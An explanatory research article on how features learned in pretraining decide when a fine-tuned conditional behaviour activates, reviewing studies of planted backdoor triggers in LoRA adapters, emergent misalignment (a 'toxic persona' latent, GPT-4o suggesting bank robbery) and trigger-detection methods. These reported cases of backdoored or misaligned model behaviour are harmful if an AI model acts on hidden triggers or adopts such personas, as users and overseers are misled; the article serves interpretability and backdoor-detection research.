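# How features from pretraining decide when a fine-tuned behaviour switches on

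## What does it mean for a pretrained feature to gate a fine-tuned behaviour?

A large language model forms most of its concepts during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Often they want a conditional behaviour, which appears only on some inputs. A company may want a chat model to refuse dangerous requests and answer the rest, or a researcher may plant a trigger phrase that sets off a bad response in order to study such backdoors. In both cases the model has to detect the condition, and pretraining has already given it ways to detect many things. Which of these does the fine-tuned model use, and does knowing this let us predict which inputs will trigger the behaviour?

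Suppose a developer wants a chat model to answer in numbered checklists, but only when the system prompt (text placed before the conversation to set the model's role) makes it a nurse. Half of the training examples begin with "You are a nurse" and contain checklist answers. The other half have no system prompt and contain ordinary prose. The users' questions are everyday ones, the same in both halves. After training, the model handles every fresh example of this kind correctly. It may have tied checklists to the concept of a nurse, but it may equally have tied them to medicine, or merely to the presence of a system prompt. All three fit the training data perfectly. They come apart on new prompts:

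| New prompt | Tied to "nurse" | Tied to "medicine" | Tied to "a system prompt is present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a night nurse on a children's ward" | checklist | checklist | checklist |
| "You are a pharmacist" | prose | checklist | checklist |
| "You are a tax adviser" | prose | prose | checklist |
| No system prompt; the user asks about a fever | prose | checklist | prose |

The intended condition is the set of inputs on which the developer wants checklists. The trigger is the phrase "You are a nurse", which marks those inputs in training. Leakage is a checklist on any other input. The gate is the internal signal whose value determines whether the checklist appears.

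Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created a real case of this ambiguity in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the internal states of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fitted gender as well as profession. On a balanced set, with men and women in both jobs, the classifier's outputs matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, which shows that it relied more on gender, the concept it was not meant to learn. A classifier on a tiny model is very different from a chat model with a persona, so the percentages do not carry over, but the same problem arises when training data fits two concepts equally well.

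### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. For example, the further an activation extends along the "medicine" direction, the more strongly the model represents medicine at that token. Such a direction is called a feature direction, and it is a pretrained feature if the model had it before the fine-tuning under study.

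These directions take some work to find because the individual entries of the vector seldom match single concepts. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The sum is x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε, where the vᵢ are the dictionary's directions, the fᵢ are their strengths (nearly all zero on any given token), b is a constant and ε is whatever the dictionary misses. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents, and usually name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

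The name given to a direction is a guess about what it does, which interventions can test. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding the "medicine" direction makes the model answer a gardening question with a checklist, that direction can cause the behaviour. Ablation removes a direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Marks and colleagues traced their classifier's decisions to 67 latents, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. With no further training, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% and accuracy on gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. So the classifier had already been detecting profession along with a stronger gender signal, which shows that a gate can be a mixture of features.

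Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how much the output changes. If an activation from a run with a nurse prompt produces a checklist in a run with no system prompt, then the activation at that layer and token carries the information that triggers the checklist. The two runs can also come from different models, such as one before fine-tuning and one after.

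Much of the evidence comes from models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA, with BA scaled by a constant. A maps the incoming activation to a few numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. The pair is called an adapter, and its rank is how many numbers A passes to B.

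### The gate and the payload

In a rank-1 adapter, A and B are single vectors, a and b, and the adapter changes the output by (a · x)b for an incoming activation x. The number a · x sets how large the change is on that input, and b determines what the change consists of. Since a is the adapter's read direction, a · x is the natural place to look for the gate. The vector b belongs to the payload, meaning the behaviour that the gate switches on and the internal signals that produce it. If a lies along "medicine", a pharmacist prompt gives a large a · x and the model produces a checklist, which the developer could not have predicted by inspecting b.

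Experiments on planted triggers support this division. *LoRAScan* (2026) compared the numbers that A computes on prompts with and without the trigger in 75 adapters. In every adapter, prompts containing the trigger produced spikes at particular tokens that were larger than is typical for clean prompts. This shows that a signal of the condition is present on the read side, but not which concept the spikes represent.

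In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the concept itself. They trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible, then gave it the vectors of rank-1 adapters in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Thirty-two of the adapters had a common word as their trigger, such as "Norway" or "violin", and an unrelated list of words as their payload. When the model was given only the read direction, 69% of its texts named the trigger, counting whichever sign of the vector worked better (35% over both signs). When it was given the write direction, the counterpart of b, 85% contained a word from the payload. One can therefore recover the gate and the payload separately, from two halves of the same weight change. The weight changes from larger adapters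 and full fine-tuning do not separate as cleanly.

The best-known pretrained feature in this area is on the payload side. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can produce broad harmful behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the cause using an SAE trained on the model's activations over pretraining text. They ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their activity rose after harmful fine-tuning, steered with the top thousand, and kept the ten with the most control over misalignment. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models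 suppressed them. The pretraining passages that activate it most strongly are mainly toxic speech by morally questionable characters.

On this account, the villain persona existed before fine-tuning, and training on bad advice made it more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated the persona's origins in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four open models, and steering with just one of them pushed Gemma 3 27B to 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% from harmful fine-tuning. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The top-ranked documents featured villains, domination, coercive control and, for some features, sarcasm. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another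 model had written from them did, at rates up to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs made from random documents under the same settings. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning ties a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant role rather than creating a new one.

That is plausible, but the tracing is indirect. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the web documents are a stand-in, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped form it. Both studies also ranked the entries of a fixed dictionary, so neither could have found a feature that the dictionary lacked. Neither study addresses the gate, because the harmful training data contained no trigger. From the toxic persona latent we learn what got switched on, but little about what would do the switching if the data had contained a trigger.

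### Three arrangements

How might the checklist model implement its condition? There are at least three possibilities, and they leave different traces.

The fine-tuned behaviour may depend on a feature the model learned in pretraining. In that case, the model already represented "nurse" or "medicine", and fine-tuning connected that representation to the checklist. Fine-tuning changes the activations a lot on nurse prompts and little on others, and the size of the change correlates with the activation of some feature in the original model.

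The fine-tune may instead build a new detector. In that case the change is again large only on nurse prompts, but no single feature of the original model tracks it. Three-digit codes are a natural place to look for this, since a model is unlikely to already have a concept of 864. Sixteen of the adapters that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained had such codes as triggers. These adapters fired on 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and on 0.1% of prompts with other codes (4.5% when the code was a close neighbour). None of the texts generated from their read directions named the code. This doesn't establish that codes need new features while common words attach to old ones, because the tool that generates the texts may just work badly on these adapters. Only 21% of the texts generated from their write directions named the payload, even though the payloads were ordinary words.

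Prasanth K (2026) makes a more direct claim of novelty in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*. The study trained new SAEs on the changes that LoRA makes to the activations of Gemma-2-9B and compared their directions with those of an SAE for the original model. The average best match had a cosine similarity of 0.071, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is very low, but it is about what chance would give for the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions. The result would look the same if much of the new dictionary had hardly moved from its random starting point. The comparison also covers only what the adapters write, and an adapter can write a direction unlike any in the original dictionary while reading a concept the original model already had.

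Crosscoders are SAEs trained on two models at once so that their latents can be sorted into shared and exclusive ones. This sorting can go wrong in two ways. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), standard crosscoders favour shared latents, which would hide a new detector. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that a latent can also look exclusive to the chat model when the base model contains the same information but the crosscoder has spread it over other latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models. It recovered latents relevant to the behaviour in all ten of its fine-tuned test models, compared with six for an earlier method. However, the check on those latents included steering, which doesn't distinguish gates from payload latents because both pass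 equally easily.

The last possibility is that the fine-tune adds the same change everywhere, on nurse prompts and tax prompts alike, and the model's circuits from pretraining supply the condition. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that on several tasks a LoRA adapter in Gemma 3 12B pushed activations along nearly the same line whatever the text, including a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise recovered the full effect of its fine-tunes with one added vector. This is unsurprising for an unconditional behaviour, but Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a single vector for a backdoor task, in which the model should choose risky options when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector to the last token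 before the answer on every prompt, and the choices still depended on the trigger, with accuracy near 100% on unseen prompts of the same kind.

Their tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a token collects information from earlier tokens. Each token has a query, and it receives values from earlier tokens whose keys match that query. The trigger's tokens may happen to carry a value that pushes the model towards risk. The added vector would then change the last token's query so that it picks up this value, which is absent from prompts without the trigger. Patching the original model's queries back in stopped the trigger from working, as this explanation predicts. But the evidence is thin. Neither the vector nor LoRA passed a harder test, getting the model to report that it had a backdoor, and the measurements of near-constant LoRA changes did not include the backdoor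 task. These results show that a uniform change can produce a conditional behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning on a condition works this way. If it does, a pretrained feature may still gate the behaviour, but the adapter's read direction is the wrong place to look for it.

The boundary between reading an old feature and building a new detector is also blurred. A vector a that combines "nurse" with "system prompt" uses only old features, but it doesn't equal any one of them. The practical question is how much of the gate's behaviour the old features predict.

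### The prediction

If a pretrained feature gates a fine-tuned behaviour, the behaviour should appear wherever that feature is active, whether or not the designer had those inputs in mind. Researchers can predict where it will appear by running the model from before fine-tuning on new prompts and recording how active the candidate feature is on each. The fine-tuned model should then produce more checklists where the feature is more active. Measuring the feature in the original model guards against choosing a signal afterwards because it matches the checklists, since such a signal would predict them trivially.

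Several results would count against a candidate feature. It might be strongly active on a batch of prompts that get plain prose, or inactive on prompts that get checklists. Steering with it might have no effect. The behaviour might also persist when the feature is ablated, but this is weaker evidence. If "nurse" and "medicine" both feed the gate, removing one may change little, so the result counts only against the idea that one feature alone gates the behaviour.

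Prompts about pharmacists and nurses have similar wording, which alone would lead us to expect some leakage between them. The useful tests are therefore prompts on which wording and concept disagree. For example, "You are a nurse shark in a children's story" repeats the trigger almost word for word but has little to do with medicine. Another test is a Finnish system prompt that sets up a hospital pharmacist, which is entirely medical but shares hardly any words with the training data. If the model writes checklists in response to the shark prompt, the gate is not "medicine".

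## Why does training attach the behaviour to one feature and not another?

"Nurse" and "medicine" fit the checklist data equally well, so the labels alone cannot explain why one of them becomes the gate. Much of the reason is how gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a weight matrix. The calculation below covers a single matrix and ignores most of what makes a language model complicated, but it makes definite predictions, and some evidence from large models supports them.

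### How a weight matrix stores its training inputs

A layer multiplies an incoming activation x by a weight matrix W, giving an output y = Wx. For each training example, backpropagation computes how the loss L (the measure of error that training reduces) would change if y changed slightly. The error signal is e = −η ∂L/∂y, where η is the learning rate, and it points the way the output should have moved. Because yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, the weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only through yᵢ, and in proportion to xⱼ. Its update is therefore eᵢxⱼ, and the update of the whole matrix is the outer product exᵀ. Starting from W₀, training on T examples gives

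W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ

and the trained layer responds to a new activation x with

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ · x).

So the new input receives every correction made during training, each weighted by the dot product of the new input's activation and that training example's activation. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) sets out this result for modern networks and traces it to work on the perceptron in the 1960s. The result is exact for any linear layer trained with plain gradient descent. It is an approximation for most language models, because they train with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient. The paper also points out that an input at right angles to all the training inputs gets W₀x, as if the training had never happened.

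Suppose that every error signal in the checklist data lies along one payload direction b, with nurse examples pushing the output towards b and prose examples pushing it away. The sum then simplifies to baᵀ, the rank-1 form from the previous section. The read direction a is the sum of the nurse examples' activations minus the sum of the prose examples' activations, with each activation weighted by the size of that example's push. If all examples push equally hard and the two halves are the same size, a is proportional to the nurse examples' mean activation minus the prose examples' mean activation, so a feature that is equally active in both halves cancels out.

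But examples do not all push equally hard, because the error signal depends on how wrong the model currently is. Before fine-tuning, the model seldom writes checklists, so there is little to correct on a prose example. If the developer sampled the prose answers from the model itself, their pushes initially average out to zero. At first, a is therefore close to the mean of the positives alone. As a grows, the model starts to write checklists on the negative prompts too, and the negatives then push back in proportion to how often this happens. If w is the negatives' total push as a fraction of the positives', the read direction is proportional to m₊ − w·m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are the mean activations of the positives and negatives. The simple difference of means is the case w = 1.

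When w is smaller, the read direction a partly retains features common to all the training prompts. For example, every prompt in the checklist data is in English, so some of the "English" direction may remain in a. A Finnish prompt would then score lower even if the gate were otherwise purely medical.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, each activation has three features, (nurse, medicine, formal tone), with directions at right angles to one another. The nurse prompts have activation (1, 2, 0.5). Their medicine feature is stronger than their nurse feature, as might happen if medicine is a broader concept and more common in the pretraining text. Ordinary negatives have activation (0, 0.2, 0.5).

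With w = 1, the read direction is (1, 2, 0.5) − (0, 0.2, 0.5) = (1, 1.8, 0), so formal tone no longer affects the score. A nurse prompt scores 1 × 1 + 1.8 × 2 = 4.6 and an ordinary negative scores 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Suppose the checklist appears when the score is above 2.48, the midpoint between the mean scores of the positives and the negatives. A medical question with no nurse in the prompt, (0, 2, 0.5), scores 3.6, so it also gets a checklist. Training never corrects this because the training data contains no such question.

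Now replace the ordinary negatives with near-misses, which are medical questions without a nurse that have prose answers. The mean of the negatives becomes (0, 2, 0.5) and the read direction becomes (1, 0, 0). Medicine now cancels just as formal tone did, and the leak disappears. A half-and-half mixture of ordinary negatives and near-misses gives a result in between:

| Negatives in training | Read direction | Nurse prompt | Ordinary prompt | Medical question, no nurse | Midpoint |
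|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | (1, 1.8, 0) | 4.6 | 0.36 | 3.6 (leaks) | 2.48 |
| Half ordinary, half near-miss | (1, 0.9, 0) | 2.8 | 0.18 | 1.8 (just below) | 1.895 |
| All near-miss | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The half-and-half gate works on these prompts, but only by a small margin. A slightly more medical question, (0, 2.2, 0.5), scores 1.98 and gets a checklist. A less medical nurse prompt, (1, 0.9, 0.5), scores 1.81 and gets prose, although it meets the intended condition. With the threshold at the midpoint, the original medical question wrongly gets a checklist whenever the gap between positives and negatives is larger on medicine than on nurse. If a fraction q of the negatives are near-misses, the gap is 1.8(1 − q) on medicine and 1 on nurse, so the error stops once near-misses make up about 44% of the negatives. That percentage depends entirely on the invented strengths.

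These calculations all assume w = 1, which flatters the ordinary negatives. Early in training the read direction is roughly (1, 2, 0.5). Nurse prompts then score 5.25, ordinary negatives 0.65 and near-misses 4.25. Checklists hardly leak onto the ordinary negatives, which therefore have little to correct and subtract little from the read direction. The near-misses score almost as high as the positives, so checklists leak onto them early and they push back hard. They do more work per example because they are the prompts on which the gate is wrong. (Experiments with near-miss negatives come in a later section.)

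Real feature directions are unlikely to be at right angles, especially for concepts as closely related as nurse and medicine. Suppose these two directions have unit length and a dot product of 0.3. Training with near-misses as the only negative examples still makes the nurse direction the read direction, but medicine now adds 0.3 times its strength to every score. Nurse prompts score 1.6 and near-misses score 0.6, so the threshold at the midpoint is 1.1. A question twice as medical as the near-misses scores 1.2 and switches the behaviour on, even though the gate reads only the nurse direction.

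### What LoRA does to the read direction

Ignoring the scaling constant, one example changes LoRA's matrix B by e(Ax)ᵀ and its matrix A by (Bᵀe)xᵀ. Training usually starts with a random A and a B full of zeros, so the adapter adds nothing at first (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*). While B is zero, A's update is zero too, so the first step changes only B. Early in training, the adapter therefore responds to a new input x with roughly Σ eₜ(Axₜ · Ax), which is the earlier formula with the dot products taken after a random projection.

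If A has many rows, its random projection roughly preserves dot products, so the adapter responds much as a full matrix would. In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single random vector a, so the input direction it picks out at the start is arbitrary. Once b is no longer zero, training adds the corrections (b · eₜ)xₜ to a, which starts to move towards the difference of means.

How far A moves seems to depend on the rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed a single adapter in the limit of large width and large rank, with a simplified stand-in for Adam. When A starts random and B starts at zero, as is usual, changes to A affect the output less and less as the rank grows, with the effect vanishing in the limit. A stays close to its random starting point, and the learning happens in B. If the starting values are swapped,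 the adapter does learn through changes to A. Yang and colleagues' survey also includes methods that freeze a random A and train only B without losing performance.

In a high-rank adapter, the individual rows of A may reveal little about the gate, because the effective read direction for a payload direction b is AᵀBᵀb, which depends on both A and B. Rank-1 adapters are easier to interpret. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a text generator that could often name the trigger from A alone, which would have been impossible if A had stayed random.

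### Why strong features win

In the linear model, a feature's contribution to the score is its strength on the new prompt multiplied by the gap in its strength between positives and negatives in training, so a feature with no gap contributes nothing. Doubling a feature's strength everywhere doubles both factors and quadruples its contribution. A weak feature therefore contributes little, even if it marks the condition well. In the first row of the table, the medicine feature supplies 3.6 of the nurse prompts' 4.6 points, although it and the "nurse" feature both separate the positives from the negatives perfectly.

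Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested the dot-product idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code and on bad medical or financial advice. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. After fine-tuning, they measured how similar the change in that prompt's activation was to the changes in the training prompts' activations. At the last token of the prompt in layer 32, halfway through the model, overlap before fine-tuning explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. So if a prompt's activation resembled the training prompts' activations in the original model, fine-tuning tended to change it in a similar way.

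The test covers only part of the argument. Its training data had no negatives, so it could not check whether features common to positives and negatives cancel. It also compared the directions of the changes, whereas a gate depends on their size. The relation was much weaker in the final layer (26%) and for activations averaged over all the prompt's tokens (25% in layer 32). In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that the original model's activations on a question predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmful or misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers were. Some of this may be unrelated to the fine-tuning data, since certain questions lead to worse answers from any model.

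The idea that fine-tuning favours the features easiest to extract from the pretrained model predates today's chat models. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, to sort sentences into two classes that differed in both a linguistic property and a surface property, whether the word "the" came before "a". Both rules fitted the training examples perfectly, just as "nurse" and "medicine" do. RoBERTa tended to follow the linguistic rule only after pretraining on a lot of text, which shows that a model's preference between two equally good rules can come from pretraining.

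Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which feature a fine-tuned model would use. They paired a target feature, which always gave the right label, with a spurious feature that usually accompanied it. In our example, the target would be "nurse" and the spurious feature "medicine". They measured how extractable each feature was by training a classifier to detect it and computing a description length, which is low when the classifier becomes accurate quickly. Then they fine-tuned models on data with varying shares of near-miss negatives, which have the spurious feature but not the target, and recorded the smallest share at which the model classified almost perfectly.

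The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer near-misses (examples that contradict the spurious feature) the model needed. Across 20 feature pairs, the rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models used it even without near-misses in the data. In a companion experiment with a small network and artificial sequences, an easy target, "the number 1 appears", needed near-misses in only 0.1% of the data. When the target was "the first number equals the last", the network kept using the spurious feature even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

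Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and they did not change a feature's extractability to see whether the model's choice changed with it. Extractability is also broader than strength. A feature is easier to learn if it is strong, but also if it lies along a single direction instead of being spread over a complicated combination.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, manipulated strength directly. They separated a feature's predictivity (how often it agrees with the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Their artificial inputs contained two features, each multiplied by an adjustable factor. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. If that factor was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was the less predictive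 feature. Similarly, when the inputs were pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, an image classifier relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. These experiments are causal evidence that strength matters, but the networks were trained from scratch, so pretraining did not determine the strengths.

Later work extends the finding but doesn't settle what "easy" means. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied Lovering and colleagues' test to reinforcement learning and found the bias named in its title. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained new classifiers on the internal representations of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. The classifiers favoured the easy feature,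 and the better both features predicted the label, the more they favoured it. This bias is a particular concern for data like the checklist set, where both features predict the label perfectly.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the same two factors to multilingual models. It hypothesises that a model represents a text's language strongly when the language is both informative about the answer and easy to recognise. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. That study therefore uses parities (whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones) and treats the number of bits as the difficulty. Concepts like "nurse" have no comparable measure, so researchers have to measure how extractable each feature is in a language model, and the ranking of two features may depend on the layer and the method.

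### Where the linear model should fail

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks had little bias towards available features, but that a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one and greater depth made it worse. They also proved a version of this for wide two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions that included little variation within each class. The finding about linear networks seems to contradict the worked example, which is linear and favours medicine because medicine is strong.

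The difference probably comes from the data. In their experiments, neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so there is a single best linear classifier. Training can reach it whatever the features' strengths, because the weight on a weak feature grows to compensate. In the checklist data, both features separate the halves perfectly, so infinitely many classifiers make no errors, and the features' strengths affect which one training reaches. Under Hermann and colleagues' formula for nonlinear networks with ReLU units, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of strength and class separation. This product is the gap between class means, which also sets the read direction in the linear model. Nonlinearity may therefore keep the same ranking of features but strengthen the preference for the top-ranked one.

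Long training can also change the read direction. The difference of means gives every negative the same weight, but as training continues, examples that the model already gets right stop contributing. When a linear classifier trains for a very long time on perfectly separable data with the usual loss, its read direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends only on the hardest examples. In the half-and-half case those are the near-misses, so the read direction would drift from (1, 0.9, 0) towards (1, 0, 0). Even a handful of near-misses would eventually be enough. With only ordinary negatives, however, the widest margin lies along (1, 1.8, 0), the same direction as the difference of means, so further training would not remove that leak.

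Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a reason to doubt that a handful of near-misses is always enough. They studied linear networks trained with squared error on clusters of examples. The networks learn the features of larger clusters faster, and those features keep more influence after training converges. The size of this advantage depends on how much the examples within each cluster vary. For two clusters with means of length 1 at right angles, one holding 90% of the examples and the other 10%, their formula gives the two features weights of 0.99 and 0.91 if the variance within clusters is 0.01. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. Real prompts vary a good deal, so a small group of near-misses may never outweigh the rest of the data. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in small nonlinear networks and an image classifier,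 but did not test language models.

A language model also has many layers, and an adapter can read a different direction in each. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) fine-tuned a 64-layer Qwen model with a rank-1 adapter on each of the seven weight matrices in every layer, which gives 448 read directions. Earlier adapters change the inputs to later ones. *LoRAScan* found the trigger's signal much easier to detect in about 5% of the adapter locations than in all of them together, so the average read direction is probably a poor guide to the gate. The linear model also omits attention, which apparently supplied the condition in the constant-vector backdoor of Wang, Engels and colleagues.

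Finally, the calculation treats features as fixed while the weights change, which is often reasonable. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights only slightly relative to their size and leaves their leading directions largely intact. Weak features may be less stable. In networks trained from scratch, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that training suppressed features the classifier did not use, sometimes even ones that predicted the label perfectly. If something similar happens in fine-tuning, a feature that has slightly less influence on the behaviour than another early on may weaken, and the gap between them may grow.

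*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for how pretraining affects the features a simple network uses after fine-tuning. The network fits the fine-tuning data with the smallest total penalty, and each feature has its own penalty, which grows with its weight. Depending on the initial weights, features that were useful in pretraining can have a smaller penalty. When features stay fixed during fine-tuning (the "lazy" regime), the penalty rises with the square of a feature's weight, so the network relies on several features. When features change (the "rich" regime), the penalty rises roughly in proportion to the weight, which favours relying on a few.

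If weights on nurse and medicine carry the same penalty, the lazy solution for the checklist data with ordinary negatives is the same mixture as before, (1, 1.8, 0). In the rich regime, the solution with the lowest penalty uses medicine alone, because medicine separates the two halves further for the same weight. A medical question with no nurse would then score as high as a nurse prompt. Anguita and colleagues confirmed that initial weights affect fine-tuning in image classifiers and in small transformers doing modular arithmetic, but it is unclear which regime describes a chat model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.

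Which feature the behaviour attaches to may depend on the training method as well as the data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on insecure code and compared the weight changes with a misalignment direction that the model already had. The LoRA weight change was 3.7 times as concentrated along that direction as expected by chance. Its projection onto the direction shrank as the LoRA rank rose but stayed positive, while full fine-tuning on the same code gave a negative projection. The direction belongs to the payload rather than the gate, and there were only four runs for each combination of method and data. But if the training method can reverse how a fine-tune relates to an existing payload feature, full fine-tuning may produce a different gate from the one found in a LoRA adapter trained on the same examples.

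## How can one find out which feature is the gate?

Because the training data does not settle which feature a given model uses, researchers have to test candidates inside the model. Five tests are useful, shown here for the candidate "medicine" in the checklist model:

| Test | Result that favours "medicine" | What this result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The original model already represents medicine | The fine-tuned model may make no use of it |
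| Separation | The feature is strong on prompts that get checklists and weak on prompts that get prose | Anything that accompanies checklists would pass, including the words of the trigger |
| Removal | Ablating the feature turns the checklists into prose | The ablation may have damaged the ability to write checklists, not the condition |
| Addition | Adding the feature to a gardening question produces a checklist | The direction may belong to the payload, or start the behaviour by a route the model does not normally use |
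| Prediction | The feature's strength predicts which new kinds of prompt get checklists | Another feature may be strong on the same prompts |

Prediction comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is still a correlation, so it needs support from removal or addition.

The tests can give different results. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning, often with the word "Wait", and tries another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtracks often, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from. They ran both models over the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from shortly before each backtrack and subtracted the average over all the texts. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so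 the original model already represented something close to the relevant signal. Adding the original model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction did, but adding either direction to the original model had no such effect.

This difference between the models helps distinguish a gate from a payload. The original checklist model has no link from medicine to checklists, so adding the "medicine" direction should produce checklists only after fine-tuning. Adding a payload direction such as "numbered list" should produce them in both models. By this standard, the backtracking direction looks like an input that the model learned to use during fine-tuning. It also raises the probability of "wait" or "but" only slightly by direct effect, which is evidence against the simplest payload explanation.

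Yet the direction predicted backtracking poorly. It was active across much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive and sometimes carried on when it was active. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals the model combines. A feature that can start a behaviour therefore may not be what normally determines when the behaviour starts.

Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though less than the backtracking direction did, so an addition test needs a random direction for comparison. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) includes one in its study of how models abandon a correct answer to follow a cue in the prompt. It uses Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning as an assistant. Adding the difference between the two models' activations at one early layer made the original model follow the cue at a rate of 0.87, compared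 with 0.78 for the fine-tuned model. A random direction had no effect. However, 45 of the 120 test items shared a question with an item used to compute the direction.

That direction works in the original model, which fits the arrangement in which fine-tuning adds a similar push everywhere and older circuits determine when the behaviour switches on. It is probably not a gate that fine-tuning learned to read. In versions of the model fine-tuned on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, patching eight attention heads undid 54–73% of the switches to the cued answer, while patching random heads undid at most 3%.

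### Trigger words and chosen responses

A more basic problem with the separation test is that the prompts that get checklists share three properties. They contain the words "You are a nurse", they involve the concept of a nurse, and by the last token the model is about to write a checklist. Subtracting the average activation on other prompts from the average on these gives a direction that may encode any of the three. A direction for the words alone would miss paraphrases of the trigger, and one for the upcoming response would track the checklists almost perfectly without showing what caused them.

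In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found SAE latents that detected a trigger almost perfectly but had little influence on the behaviour. With refusals, it is also easy to mistake the response for the condition that causes it. A chat model refuses most harmful requests, so a direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones could represent either harmfulness or the decision to refuse.

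In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had accepted and harmless requests that they had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of the model's response. After the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether the model refused. The same method can therefore find the condition at one token and the response a few tokens later.

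They used steering to confirm the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal directions. They appended a question to a harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, so that the normal answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved the models towards "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction still produced "No". On an ordinary request, adding either direction causes refusals, so the usual addition test would not have distinguished them.

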